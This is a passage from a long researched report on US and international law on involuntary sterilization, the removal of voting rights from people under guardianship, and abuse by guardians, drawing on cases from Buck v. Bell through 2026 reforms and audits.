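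The last argument was that Virginia treated people unequally by sterilizing those in institutions but not similar people outside them. Holmes replied that a state may start with those it can reach, and that sterilizing and releasing some inmates would make room for others. Justice Pierce Butler dissented. Commentators usually attribute his dissent to his Catholicism, but he wrote no opinion explaining it.

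### How typical was Buck's case?

Lombardo's sources are good evidence of how the Colony obtained its ruling. Board members and lawyers wrote to each other without expecting a historian to read their letters, and the minutes recorded decisions that the public record left out. Together, these documents show step by step how her foster family's embarrassment led to Buck's diagnosis, and how the appointment of a guardian led to her being represented by a lawyer friendly to the Colony.

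The same sources can't show how often this happened, because the Colony selected Buck for a test case rather than at random. The Colony wanted a strong case, and if hers was one, the evidence against other patients may have been no better. But Whitehead's conduct was part of a planned lawsuit, and most patients never had a lawsuit, so his conduct may not be typical of how other patients were treated.

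Some of the records do concern ordinary cases. The minutes approving the earlier sterilizations don't record why Priddy chose those patients, and there is no sign that anyone reviewed his choices carefully. Shelton also routinely represented many patients at once, which shows that the guardian's role was weak for years, not just in Buck's case. But all this evidence comes from one institution. Mistaken labels are harder to count, because the patients most likely to leave evidence of being mislabeled were those who later found a lawyer, a journalist or a historian.

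### The scale of sterilization and the widening category

Buck's defeat encouraged other states, and twenty passed sterilization laws in the next ten years, most modelled closely on Virginia's. In all, 32 states had such a law at some point. Virginia sterilized more than 8,300 people between 1927 and 1972. California sterilized about 20,000, more than any other state, and North Carolina's program lasted until 1977, according to Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell*. Lombardo put the national total at 60,000, but a more recent figure is almost 70,000.

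Within Virginia, the number of sterilizations at each institution partly reflected who ran it. Cardinal News' *100 years ago Virginia authorized forced sterilizations and a paper genocide* (2024) reports that the Colony and Western State Hospital performed the most. Their superintendents had done much to get the law passed, and Joseph DeJarnette of Western State had also testified against Buck.

The category of people who could be sterilized grew as these laws spread. Indiana's 1907 law, reproduced in Clio's *1907 Indiana Eugenics Law*, covered "confirmed criminals, idiots, imbeciles and rapists". Idiots and imbeciles were the two lowest grades of intellectual disability. Virginia's law added epilepsy, some forms of insanity, and feeblemindedness, a term that included the much larger group called "morons". The law could therefore be applied to someone like Carrie Buck, who could read, work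 and look after children.

Although officials justified sterilization by patients' incapacity, Priddy preferred to sterilize the more capable ones. The first eight women he proposed to sterilize in 1916 were, according to the minutes, "of such high mental grades as might warrant their release". A woman who could hold a job outside the Colony could also become pregnant there, while a woman with a severe disability could be kept under supervision. After the operation, the Colony often placed the more capable women in private homes as cheap domestic workers, and could bring them back if anyone complained.

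The National Women's Law Center reports that poor people and prisoners were also sterilized across the country, and that officials especially targeted Black, Latina and Native women. Pressure on these women to be sterilized continued in the 1960s and 1970s, often without any eugenic law or finding of feeblemindedness.

Several other countries had similar programs. Nazi Germany's 1933 sterilization law drew on the same model statute by Harry Laughlin that Strode had used, and German doctors sterilized about 400,000 people under it. Sweden sterilized roughly 63,000 people between the 1930s and the 1970s, some at their own wish and many under pressure. Under Japan's Eugenic Protection Law, in force from 1948 to 1996, doctors sterilized about 25,000 people, including some 16,500 without their consent. In July 2024 Japan's Supreme Court held that the law had been unconstitutional and ordered the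 government to pay damages, rejecting its argument that a 20-year time limit barred the claims. Parliament passed a wider compensation law that October.

### What Skinner changed

The US Supreme Court returned to sterilization in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942). Oklahoma's law allowed the state to sterilize people with three or more felony convictions. Jack Skinner had two for armed robbery and one for stealing chickens. The Court ruled unanimously that the state could not sterilize him.

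The Court struck down Oklahoma's sterilization law on narrow grounds, holding that it violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The law exempted embezzlers, so a stranger who repeatedly stole money could be sterilized, while a clerk who repeatedly took the same amount from an employer could not. According to Pressbooks, an open textbook site, the majority relied on this unequal treatment of crimes and did not hold that people have a fundamental right that no state may override.

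*Skinner* still made sterilization laws harder to defend. Justice William O. Douglas called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man". In a passage reprinted by Open Casebook, he also wrote that courts must apply "strict scrutiny" to the way a sterilization law classifies people. This means a state needs a very strong reason for that classification, and judges do not simply accept the legislature's word the way Holmes did in *Buck*.

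But the Court did not overrule *Buck*. Douglas distinguished the two cases by repeating Holmes's point that sterilizing some Virginia inmates would let them leave and make room for others, which Oklahoma's law did not do. According to Today in Civil Liberties History, states went on sterilizing people they considered mentally defective into the 1970s.

The Supreme Court has never overruled *Buck*. An encyclopedia article, *Buck v. Bell*, describes later rulings as having "all but expressly abrogated" the decision, and a state that tried to revive eugenic sterilization today would face much stricter scrutiny. But lower courts must follow a Supreme Court ruling until the Court overrules it. In 1981 former Colony patients asked a federal court to declare their sterilizations unconstitutional. The judge cited *Buck* and refused to reopen the issue. Virginia had by then repealed its 1924 law.

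The patients could still complain that the Colony had not told them what the operation was. Under a 1985 settlement, the state opened a confidential telephone line and paid for a publicity campaign to warn former patients that they might be sterile. The state did not have to contact known patients individually. Some had presumably lived for decades without knowing, which is another reason so few cases reached the courts.

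### Sterilization by a parent's consent or petition

By the 1970s a parent's signature could authorize a sterilization, as the Colony's board had done earlier. In 1973 welfare workers in Montgomery, Alabama, were taking two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, for regular injections of Depo-Provera, a drug then being tested as a contraceptive. Minnie Lee was 14 and Mary Alice, who had an intellectual disability, was 12. Time's *Sterilized* reported that two nurses visited the family soon after the government banned the drug. The girls' father was out, and their mother, who could not read, signed a paper with an X. She thought she was agreeing to more injections, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Sterilization Abuse*, but surgeons sterilized both girls.

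The family sued the federal government, which had funded the clinic. In *Relf v. Weinberger* (1974), Judge Gerhard Gesell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that federal family planning money could not be used to sterilize people who were legally unable to consent, including minors, so a parent or guardian could not consent for them to a federally funded operation. Because some adults had agreed to sterilization after officials threatened to stop their welfare payments, Gesell also required clinics to tell patients at the outset that they would not lose any federal benefits by refusing, as *Welfare Activists Win Sterilization Case* (Who Built America?) recounts.

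According to the ruling, which Counsel Stack reproduces, federal programs were paying for the sterilization of an estimated 100,000 to 150,000 low-income people a year, nearly all of them adults. The total includes both people who chose the operation freely and people who did not, and it doesn't show how many were in each group. Who Built America?'s *Involuntary Female Sterilization in the Twentieth Century* treats the whole total as the number of women sterilized against their will.

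Linda Sparkman's mother knew that she was asking for her daughter to be sterilized. She petitioned an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, for approval in 1971, when Sparkman was 15. The petition described Sparkman as "somewhat retarded", although she attended ordinary school and had moved up each year with her class. Stump approved it the same day without a hearing. Nobody told Sparkman or appointed anyone to speak for her, and the doctors said that she was having a different operation. She learned the truth a few years later, after marrying and trying to have a baby.

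Sparkman sued the judge. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled five to three that he was immune from damages because he had acted as a judge. Without deciding that the sterilization was lawful, the majority held that even a serious error or a failure to follow proper procedure did not remove a judge's immunity.

The two mothers failed as proxies for different reasons. The Relfs' mother was on her daughters' side but did not know what she was signing, so accurate information might have protected the girls. Sparkman's mother had the information but put her own view of what was good for her daughter first. Her mother may have meant well, but Sparkman still needed someone else to argue for her and a chance to speak for herself.

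### Sterilization law in 2026

In the 1970s and 1980s, states mostly replaced their eugenic laws with laws that supporters defended as helping the disabled person. Under these laws, a judge first decides whether the person can consent to sterilization. If not, the judge usually decides whether the operation is in the person's best interests. The new laws omit society's interest in preventing the birth of disabled children, and most people sterilized in the United States today choose it themselves. But in disputed cases, a court still rules on the person's capacity first, and someone else then makes the decision.

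In January 2022 the National Women's Law Center counted 31 states, plus Washington, DC, that allowed the sterilization of disabled people without their consent. Iowa and Nevada had passed the newest of these laws in 2019. About half of these states allowed it only for people who already had a guardian. In the others, a relative, doctor or institution could also apply to have a person without a guardian sterilized. Alaska and North Carolina banned most sterilizations without consent, but their laws also stopped some disabled people from getting the operation when they wanted it. Elsewhere the law was mostly unclear, and some guardians may have treated sterilization as ordinary health care that didn't need a judge's approval.

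Nobody knows how many people this affects. States do not have to keep count, and judges usually hear the cases in private. The known cases mainly involve people with intellectual or developmental disabilities, and more women than men.

Some of these cases resemble Buck's. Tempie Johnson was 20 when her foster mother asked a court to have her sterilized. Johnson wanted children. The evidence against her included her boyfriends, her late nights, her refusal to take birth control pills and her dislike of cooking. The judge found that she clearly could not be a good mother and ordered the operation. In Pennsylvania, where the law required proof that nothing else would work, judges approved the sterilization of a woman known as CW although she had never tried the pill. But in 2008 advocates helped Kirsten Johnson of Illinois, who also wanted to be a mother, defeat her guardian's request to have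 her sterilized.

Courts generally have to provide the person with a lawyer, but in many states that lawyer may argue for sterilization even if the client has not asked for it. Many states also let the judge decide without the person present. Most do not require the court to check whether the person could understand the choice with better help, which makes it hard to tell a lack of capacity from a lack of support.

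In 2026, Colorado repealed its special procedure for asking a court to sterilize someone with an intellectual or developmental disability who could not consent, along with the rule that kept those cases confidential. The governor signed the bill on 27 March, and it took effect on 12 August. In *Colorado Senate Passes Bill Ending Forced Sterilization of People with Disabilities* (2026), Disability Law Colorado welcomed the bill as the end of forced sterilization in the state.

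The final text of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1040* (2026) is narrower than the advocates' description. It requires consent from a person who has decision-making capacity, but makes an exception for a person who lacks it when someone decides under the state's guardianship statute, another applicable law or a court order. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1040* (2026), an official summary of the bill's costs, describes a ban on sterilization without consent "unless the person is incapable of making decisions". It projects little effect on the courts because petitions were already rare. Removing Colorado from the 2022 count would leave 30 states, but the exception for people who lack capacity is a reason to keep it.

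How much protection remains will depend largely on guardianship orders. Colorado's *House Bill 26-1100* (2026), which the legislature passed in the same session, gives people under guardianship the right to a lawyer who argues for the outcome they want. It also lets them keep their ability to have children unless the judge restricts it in the order appointing the guardian and states the supporting findings.

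## Statutes and elections: taking the vote from people judged incompetent

An election, like CEV, combines many people's wishes into a single outcome, so somebody has to decide whose wishes count. Most American states bar some adults from voting because of a mental disability. These rules date from the nineteenth century, and legislators, judges and voters in several countries still disagree about whether to keep, narrow or abolish such rules.

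### From property to competence

The American colonies generally let only property owners vote. Supporters of this rule argued that a poor man had no will of his own, because he would vote as his landlord or employer told him. When states began to drop their property requirements, they instead excluded groups by name, including women, free Black people, paupers and people with mental disabilities. *The Competence Line in American Suffrage Law* (Schriner, 2002) dates the first disability bar to 1819, when Maine excluded "persons under guardianship". Massachusetts copied Maine's wording in 1821, and Delaware barred any "idiot, or insane person" in 1831. The share of states with such a bar rose from under 10% in 1820 to 81% by 1940.

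*Creating the Disabled Citizen* (Schriner and Ochs, 2002) compares two debates, about thirty years apart, over Massachusetts's bar on voting by people under guardianship. In the convention of 1820–21, one delegate proposed to exclude paupers (people living on public relief), and another immediately added people under guardianship. Guardians at that time mostly looked after the property of people who might otherwise lose it and need public relief, including drunkards. The delegates therefore talked about money and independence, and nobody in the record mentioned insanity or idiocy. One delegate feared that the votes of spendthrift sailors would really be "the votes of their owners".

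By 1853 the delegates understood the same clause as a rule about mental capacity. One said that "idiots and insane" people were "manifestly not a part of the acting society". Between the two conventions, the state had opened its first public asylum, commissioned a report on idiocy and paid for a school for "idiots". Schriner and Ochs argue that these institutions, and the experts who ran them, helped make disability a separate political category. The clause stayed the same because voters rejected everything the 1853 convention proposed. In 1974 Massachusetts gave paupers the vote but kept the bar on people under guardianship.

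Few delegates doubted that the exclusion was right. A Louisiana delegate in 1845 called the need for it "apparent on its face". A Nebraska delegate in 1871 argued that government rests on consent and that a "lunatic" has no consent to give. Others presented the exclusion as protection. Schriner quotes a delegate to Louisiana's 1898 convention who compared taking the vote from weak and ignorant people to keeping sharp tools away from a child. He was defending restrictions on a large part of the state's population, and the convention's main purpose was to stop Black men from voting.

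Delegates also assumed that other people would look after those who could not vote. At the 1853 convention in Massachusetts, a Mr. Morton asked whether legislators neglected women, children, foreigners or the insane, and said he thought not. Earlier in the convention, a Mr. Wallace had argued that legislators at most exercised "a sort of guardianship" over people without a vote, and that guardianship was not representation. CEV's supporters make a version of Morton's argument when they leave animals out of the extrapolation base and trust humans to protect them. Virginia's history is evidence against Morton's view. The state barred people "of unsound mind" from voting in 1830, and in 1924 its legislators authorized their sterilization. A few thousand more voters might not have stopped that law, but the legislators failed to protect people who had no vote.

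The delegates were much less sure how to identify the people they wanted to exclude. A Louisiana delegate predicted that rival parties would accuse each other's voters of being of unsound mind, and that election officials would take sides. In Massachusetts, a Mr. Hathaway preferred to keep the words "under guardianship", since a court would then already have ruled on the matter. He did not want the selectmen, the elected officials who ran each town, to decide on election day who was an idiot. Another delegate conceded that the line between an idiot and a responsible citizen was as hard to find as the moment when daylight ends, but he did not think this was a reason to let idiots vote.

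Hathaway wanted guardianship to be a safeguard against partisan abuse, and it is, because a clerk at the polling station cannot invent a court order. But the court that made the order was usually deciding whether someone could manage money or live safely, and may never have considered whether they could vote.

### State laws in 2026

The Bazelon Center, a legal advocacy group for people with mental disabilities, sorted the states' rules into five categories in its October 2026 voter guide.

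| Rule | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Bars people who are under guardianship or whom a court has found mentally incompetent | 14 |
| Bars people under guardianship only if a court finds that they lack the capacity to vote | 21, plus Washington, DC |
| Bars people who are "non compos mentis" (not of sound mind) | 4 |
| Uses terms such as "idiots", "insane persons" or "of unsound mind" | 7 |
| Has no restriction based on disability | 10 |

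The numbers add up to 56 because the categories overlap, since a state can have one rule in its constitution and another in its statutes. Minnesota's constitution, for example, bars people under guardianship from voting, while its guardianship statute presumes that they keep the vote. In 2012 a federal judge ruled that the two were compatible, and a state judge ruled that they conflicted and that the constitutional bar was invalid.

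*Democracy Denied for Disabled Americans*, a report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, lists nine states that bar people under guardianship from voting: Arizona, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri, South Carolina, Tennessee, Utah, Virginia and West Virginia. Bazelon lists 14, and much of the difference probably comes from how each group treats official interpretations of the law. Bazelon starts from the wording of the law, and notes that in some of its 14 states the attorney general has read that wording to allow people under guardianship to vote if they have the capacity to do so. Counting only the states where guardianship actually ends the right to vote would give a lower number.

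Even the shorter list includes disputed cases. In 2024 Mother Jones counted seven states, leaving out Mississippi and classing Arizona as a state where a judge can let a person under guardianship vote. Missouri is on both lists, although a federal appeals court held in 2007 that Missouri judges could preserve someone's vote. Two years later a Missouri court refused to restore a man's vote because it read the state constitution as leaving it no choice. *Voting Rights of Individuals Subject to Guardianship*, a guide for lawyers from the National Disability Rights Network, cites both rulings and puts the number of states with blanket bans at 12 or more.

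The oldest wording now has the least practical effect. According to Bazelon, officials rarely enforce bars on "idiots" or "insane persons" because almost nobody can work out whom they cover. Alabama's constitution once listed "all idiots and insane persons" alongside murderers, vagrants and people guilty of "miscegenation". *Defining and Assessing Capacity to Vote* (Hurme and Appelbaum, 2006) notes that this list lasted until 1996. Ohio's constitution still bars any "idiot, or insane person", but people under guardianship there can vote.

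Many people under guardianship who can still vote do not know it. Maria Town, who runs the American Association of People with Disabilities, went to an Ohio group home to register voters and found that many residents under guardianship did not know they were eligible. Bazelon also reports that some election officials have refused to register people with guardians, or have made residents of institutions take tests that other voters do not face. Such practices can keep a person from voting even in a state with no legal bar. Nobody knows how many people have lost the vote, partly because there is no reliable count of adults under guardianship.

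### Virginia and Wisconsin in 2026

Until recently, Virginia took the vote from anyone found mentally incompetent. Full guardianship accounted for 96% of the state's guardianship orders between 2015 and 2021, according to the Center for American Progress. Judges granted more than 4,000 guardianships in that period, and only ten people had their rights restored.

In November 2026 Virginians voted to change this by amending the state constitution. Garcia (2026), in *Virginia restores the right to vote for people under guardianship*, reported about 56% in favour in the count early the next morning. The amendment keeps a competence test. Under the wording legislators introduced in 2025, people under guardianship can vote unless a court finds that they lack "the capacity to understand the act of voting". Virginia therefore moves from the first row of Bazelon's table to the second. The amendment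 also restored the vote to people who had been in prison, so the result does not show what Virginians think about guardianship alone.

Wisconsin already requires a separate finding about voting. The court records this finding on a form called a Notice of Voting Eligibility, so that election officials know whether the person can vote. The Wisconsin Voter Alliance sought copies of these forms under the state's public records law. In July 2026 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that the forms were confidential, according to Law Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Protects Privacy and Rights of Voters Under Guardianship*. Law Forward, a legal group, had filed a brief for organizations that represent disabled and older people, arguing that publishing the forms would expose people under guardianship to exploitation and stigma.

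Because the ruling withholds the forms, it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether judges take the vote away too readily, or whether clerks follow the judges' orders. Lombardo could show what had happened to Carrie Buck because he had read private letters and the Colony's minutes. Researchers could do similar work on voting if courts released the forms without names, or published yearly totals.

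### Doe v. Rowe

In 1965, Maine narrowed its voting bar to people under guardianship "for reasons of mental illness". Voters have since refused three times to repeal it. News On 6's *Judge strikes down voting restrictions against mentally ill under guardianship* reports that they did so in 1997 and again in 2000, when 60% were against repeal. The third vote, in 2023, was closer, with 53.4% against. By then a federal court had held the bar unconstitutional, so the vote was about deleting words that no longer had any force.

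That ruling was *Doe v. Rowe* (2001), from the US District Court for the District of Maine. The plaintiffs, whom the court called Jane, Jill and June Doe, were three women under full guardianship because of mental illness. Their guardian, a state agency, sued the state on their behalf. Robert Shelton, who was supposed to protect Carrie Buck, had never done anything similar.

Shortly before the November 2000 election, the state's lawyers said that people under guardianship could vote if a probate judge had specifically preserved that right. Jane and Jill immediately asked their local judges to do this, and nobody opposed them. Jane's judge agreed four days before the election. Jill's judge refused on the day she applied because he thought the state constitution did not allow it. June was in hospital and could not apply, but she would have had the same judge as Jill. The court observed that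 a person's chance of voting seemed to depend more on the judge than on the person's ability.

The women's psychiatrists thought all of this had little to do with whether they could vote. Jill's psychiatrist did not trust her to decide responsibly about her treatment, but he was confident she could choose a candidate based on her own strong opinions. June had earned a high school diploma while under guardianship. When her psychiatrist went through the ballot with her, she said she did not want to vote on issues she did not know about. Both women had already voted without realizing they were not allowed to.

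The state had also applied the bar unevenly. For twenty years it had told local officials that the bar covered only people under guardianship for mental illness, so a woman under guardianship for bipolar disorder lost the vote, while one under guardianship for an intellectual disability kept it. During the case the state admitted that this distinction was arbitrary. It proposed to make the rule more consistent by extending "mental illness" to cover intellectual disability, which would have taken the vote from more people. It also proposed that everyone should keep the vote unless a judge specifically found that they could not understand voting.

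The court ruled for the women on three grounds. Maine had denied them fair procedure, because nobody had warned them that they might lose the vote or considered whether they were capable of voting. It had also denied them equal protection of the law and broken the Americans with Disabilities Act, the main federal law against disability discrimination. But the court accepted a competence test that the parties had proposed, under which a person lacks the capacity to vote only if they cannot understand the nature and effect of voting well enough to make an individual choice. Because both sides supported this test, the court had little reason to consider whether a state should test anyone at all.

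Maine did not appeal, so no higher court reviewed the decision, and it does not bind other states. In 2024 the US Department of Justice took a similar position in its guidance on the Americans with Disabilities Act. It advised that states may not disqualify people simply because they have a guardian, or hold them to a higher standard than other voters.

### Turning the test into an interview

In *The Capacity to Vote of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease* (2005), Paul Appelbaum, Richard Bonnie and Jason Karlawish turned the Doe test into a short interview. The interviewer asks the person to imagine that it is election day and the state is choosing a governor. The interviewer then asks what people do when they vote and, separately, how the votes decide who wins. Finally, the interviewer reads descriptions of two candidates, hands over a written copy, and asks the person to choose. Each answer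 scores 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 6.

The researchers interviewed 33 people with Alzheimer's disease who lived at home and attended a clinic at the University of Pennsylvania. They compared people's scores on the three questions with their scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a standard test of memory and thinking. The questions took less than four minutes on average, and two raters working separately usually gave the same scores.

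Everyone with very mild dementia and most people with mild dementia scored 6. All nine people with severe dementia scored 2 or less. The 11 people with moderate dementia scored anywhere from 2 to 6, so a general test of their thinking could not show which of them understood voting. A state that used the severity of dementia as a cutoff would misjudge some of them wherever it drew the line.

Choosing a candidate was much easier than explaining an election. Of the 33 people, 29 could choose between two candidates, including at least five of the nine with severe dementia, although none of those nine did well on the questions about voting. Whether a preference should count without that understanding depends on what voting is for, which the interview results cannot establish.

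One person who fully understood voting was also marked down on the choice question because they could not decide between the candidates. Appelbaum and colleagues acknowledged that being undecided is legitimate and that the scoring should allow for it.

The researchers also tested a higher standard, with extra questions that asked people to compare the candidates, say how the result might affect their own lives, and explain why they would or would not want to vote. Some people who passed the Doe questions did badly on these. The researchers recommended against using the extra questions, partly because judging voters' reasons would invite the kind of abuse that Southern officials had practised against Black voters with literacy tests.

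The study does not show how ordinary voters would score, because nobody without dementia took the interview except about ten co-workers who tried out early drafts. The researchers could not say what score between 0 and 6 should count as a pass, and suggested that results from people without dementia would help. The sample was also small and fairly well educated, with an average of 14 years of schooling. When researchers later gave the interview to outpatients with serious, long-term mental illness, the great majority did well, which fits the evidence about the three women in Maine.

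The American Bar Association favours an easier test, under which a state could take away the vote only after a clear finding that a person cannot communicate a wish to vote, even with help (Fair Elections Center, *Inconsistent and arbitrary competency laws restrict voter access for individuals with disabilities*). A 2024 bill in Congress used a similar rule but did not pass.

The Alzheimer's study suggests how the two tests would differ. Of the fourteen people who scored 4 or less on the Doe questions, eight said they wanted to vote, including two of the three who scored 0. The Bar Association's rule would let all eight vote. Appelbaum and colleagues thought such votes might damage the integrity of elections. But states do not check whether other citizens understand voting, so some voters without a diagnosis may understand it no better.

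### The European court and the UN committee

Europe's human rights court and the UN disability committee have given opposite answers to the question *Doe* left open. Both first addressed it in cases from Hungary, which used to take the vote from everyone under guardianship.

Alajos Kiss, a Hungarian man with manic depression, was placed under partial guardianship in 2005 and lost his vote as a result. In *Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour. It accepted that a state may try to limit voting to people who can assess the consequences of their decisions. But Hungary's rule was automatic and affected about 0.75% of its voting-age population, and there was no sign that the legislature had ever weighed the interests involved. The court held that a state needs very strong reasons to restrict the rights of a group that has long suffered discrimination, and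 that it may not take away the vote without a judge assessing the individual.

The UN committee went further in *Bujdosó v. Hungary* (2013), a complaint by six people with intellectual disabilities who had also lost the vote automatically. Hungary replied that it had since changed its constitution, and that a judge would now decide each case. The committee found this was still discrimination. It relied on article 29 of the UN disability convention, which guarantees disabled people political rights on an equal basis with others and allows them to choose someone to help them vote. The article makes no exception for a particular disability or a low level of ability. In the committee's view, a state should make voting easier to understand and help disabled people vote, rather than test them to see who qualifies.

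The European Court of Human Rights had to choose between these approaches in *Caamaño Valle v. Spain* (2021). In 2013 María del Mar Caamaño Valle asked a Spanish court to extend her guardianship of her daughter, whom the judgment calls M. and who was about to turn 18. She also asked the court not to remove her daughter's right to vote. The judge granted the guardianship but took away M.'s right to vote.

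Unlike Kiss, M. was assessed individually. The judge questioned her himself and had a medical expert's report. He wrote that he was taking away her vote because other people could influence her very easily and she did not understand what her vote would do, not because she knew little about Spanish politics, which is true of many voters. A regional court added that her intellectual ability was similar to that of a child aged six to eight. Two higher Spanish courts agreed. Spain's Constitutional Court argued that article 29 exists to protect a voter's free will and requires more than "the mere insertion of the ballot paper into the ballot box".

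The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the mother by six votes to one. It found that the Spanish courts had examined M.'s situation properly, that the loss of her vote was proportionate, and that it did not stop the election from expressing the people's opinion. The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner had urged the court to protect every disabled person's right to vote. According to Vrancken (2021), a constitutional law researcher, the court explicitly rejected the UN convention's principles and applied its own rule from *Kiss*. The next year, the court applied the same rule in *Anatoliy Marinov v. Bulgaria* (2022) and found that Bulgaria had violated a man's rights by automatically taking his vote when he was placed under partial guardianship.

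More accurate assessments would not end this disagreement, because the committee would still object that only disabled people have to take them. A state could meet that objection by testing every voter, but this would bring back the literacy test in another form.

The Spanish courts had a stronger case about M.'s understanding than about her being open to influence. Many adults vote as a spouse, priest or employer suggests without losing the vote. The Constitutional Court answered that the judge had treated M.'s suggestibility as evidence of her mental development, not as a reason in itself to remove her vote. But M.'s mother, the person best placed to influence her, was asking for her to keep the vote. A court that feared the mother's influence could treat this request as a warning sign, or it could ask what safeguards would let M. vote freely. Under Spanish law at the time, the judge could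 only leave M. the vote or remove it.

### Restoring the vote in Spain, Germany and Japan

M. had regained her vote more than two years before she lost her case in Strasbourg. In December 2018 Spain repealed the courts' power to take away a disabled person's vote and cancelled every earlier order that had done so. Everyone may now vote "knowingly, freely and voluntarily", with whatever support they need. About 100,000 people regained the vote, according to estimates at the time.

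Germany and Japan made similar changes after court rulings. In 2019 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a rule that barred people who had a guardian for all their affairs from voting. One problem was that someone with the same disability could still vote if they had signed a power of attorney in time or if their family managed without a court. The change restored the vote to about 85,000 people, including some offenders whom courts had sent to psychiatric hospitals.

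In Japan, Takumi Nagoya, a woman with Down syndrome, had voted for many years. Like M.'s mother, her father asked a court for help with something other than voting. He became her guardian in 2007 to protect her money, and she lost the vote as a result. In March 2013 a Tokyo court held in her case that the ability to manage property is not the same as the ability to vote. Parliament changed the law within three months, in time for that summer's election, and about 136,000 people became eligible again.

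These changes allow a rough check on the fear that votes from people with severe impairments, or from helpers who fill in their ballots, could distort an election. The people who regained the vote made up about 0.3% of Spain's electorate, and about half that share in Germany and Japan. Even if all of them had voted and helpers had cast every vote for the same party, that party would have gained less than half a percentage point of the national vote. Real helpers support different parties, so much of the effect would cancel out. The risk is greater in local elections, where a single large care home could decide a close race. Very occasionally a national election is that close too, as when a few hundred votes in Florida decided the US presidency in 2000.

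This calculation puts an upper limit on the harm fraud could do, but it does not show how often fraud happens. Not everyone who regained the vote used it, and election results would not reveal fraud on such a small scale. Better evidence would come from prosecutions, complaints and records made at polling stations. In 2019, for example, Spain's electoral board told polling staff that they could make a note if they thought a disabled person was not voting freely and knowingly, although they could not stop the person from voting. Disability groups objected that staff would make such notes only about disabled voters.

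A state can also tackle fraud by helpers without taking away anyone's vote. The National Disability Rights Network quotes the argument that safeguards against undue influence should apply equally to all citizens, since people without disabilities can be pressured too. When Japan restored the vote, it tightened its rules on assistance so that polling staff, and not relatives, must fill in the ballot for a voter who cannot. This makes it harder for a family to steal a vote, but it works badly for a person whose gestures only the family can understand.

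## Audits and investigations: abuse in adult guardianship

A guardian may decide where a person lives, sell their house and control who visits them. Since the 1980s, journalists and government auditors in the United States have investigated how guardians use these powers. They have found terrible cases of abuse in many states, but nobody has been able to work out how common it is.

### The Associated Press series of 1987

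For the Associated Press' *Guardianship* (1987) and related articles, reporters in every state examined more than 2,200 court files on elderly people under guardianship, whom courts call wards. They chose the files at random, which none of the later federal inquiries did.

People could be made wards very easily. Judges approved 97% of petitions, according to the Los Angeles Times' data summary, *Computer Analysis Yields Portrait of Elderly Wards*. In 44% of cases the person had no lawyer, and in 34% no doctor gave an opinion. Some files listed only old age as the cause of incompetence. A woman in Vermont learned that her daughter was her guardian only when her nursing home told her she could no longer spend money without permission.

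Families may petition mostly when the need is obvious, so the approval rate does not show that judges were usually wrong. But a judge who had no medical evidence and had not met the person could not easily tell when a guardian was unnecessary. The reporters counted 49% of wards as absent from their hearings, and only 8% of the files recorded that the ward attended. Many of the remaining files presumably did not record whether the ward was there.

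Courts knew even less about what happened afterwards. In 48% of the files, the guardian's annual accounts were missing or incomplete, and only 16% contained any report on how the ward was doing. 13% of the files contained nothing after the original order. A probate judge in Rhode Island told the reporters, "I don't know where the wards are." He said he had no staff and no money to find out.

The average ward entered guardianship with about $97,500, and the guardian spent about $12,000 of it over 3.4 years. Guardians who reported taking a fee took $1,224 a year on average. These sums come from the guardians' own paperwork, which was least likely to be complete where something had gone wrong, but they do not suggest that the typical guardian was stealing from the estate.

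The series led the American Bar Association to hold a national symposium in 1988, and many states then strengthened their laws, according to the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Ensuring Trust* (2018).

### Federal inquiries since 2010

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, selected 20 closed cases of abuse by guardians for its report *Guardianships* (2010). The cases came from 15 states and the District of Columbia, and in each one a guardian had been found guilty or liable. The guardians had improperly taken $5.4 million from 158 people. One of them, an accountant, took $2 million from a 101-year-old woman in Colorado, put half of it into his company and bought a handball club.

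Investigators also found that judges had appointed people with criminal convictions or serious money problems in six cases and had failed to supervise the guardian in twelve. In eleven cases, courts and federal agencies had not properly warned each other about an abusive guardian, so the guardian could keep collecting a victim's benefits. One New York lawyer became guardian of a retired judge three years after declaring bankruptcy. The court renewed her appointment six times, and the judge's estate fell from several million dollars to almost nothing.

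GAO then tested how well states screened guardians. It invented two applicants, one with $30,000 of debt and a repossessed car, the other with a dead person's Social Security number. Both met the requirements for certification in all four states where they applied. New York required only a form and a one-day course with no test. But GAO had picked states that did not require fingerprint checks or lengthy training, so the other nine states with certification programs may have done better. Even certified applicants would have needed a judge to appoint them to a case.

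Investigators chose only cases in which the guardian was an abuser, so GAO's sample shows how abuse happens but not how often. For *Elder Abuse* (2016), GAO asked court officials in six states for figures on how often it happens, and none could supply reliable ones. The report also described eight more closed cases. Six involved professional guardians or their assistants and two involved relatives, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *GAO Study Confirms Advisor Concern for Client Elder Abuse*.

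Other evidence points towards relatives. *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023), a study funded by the Justice Department, reports that some court experts said most of the possible frauds they investigated involved family guardians. Since most guardians are relatives, neither count shows which group is more likely to steal.

The Senate Special Committee on Aging spent a year on its 2018 inquiry and received more than 100 comments from courts, state agencies, lawyers and advocates. It concluded that few safeguards remain once a guardian is in place, and that people who regain capacity rarely get their rights back. The commenters chose to write in, so their comments are better evidence of the kinds of problems that occur than of how common those problems are.

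More recent investigations have found similar problems. In 2024 the news organization ProPublica reported that New York City had more than 17,000 people under guardianship and only about a dozen judges to oversee them. One woman had lived with rats and bedbugs while the company acting as her guardian collected a monthly fee. GAO is studying guardianship again at the Senate committee's request and consulted lawyers in Nevada in 2025, according to the Legal Aid Center of Southern Nevada's *2025 Gap Annual Report*.

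### April Parks

Nevada's best-known case involved April Parks, who ran a guardianship business in Las Vegas. In August 2013 she arrived at the home of Rudy and Rennie North, a retired couple in their 70s, and told them that a court had made her their guardian. They had known nothing about it because Parks had filed an emergency petition, which let the court act before notifying them. She had supported the petition with brief letters from a doctor and from a physician's assistant who had seen Rennie once. Neither of the Norths had undergone a cognitive assessment, as Rachel Aviv reported in *The New Yorker* in 2017.

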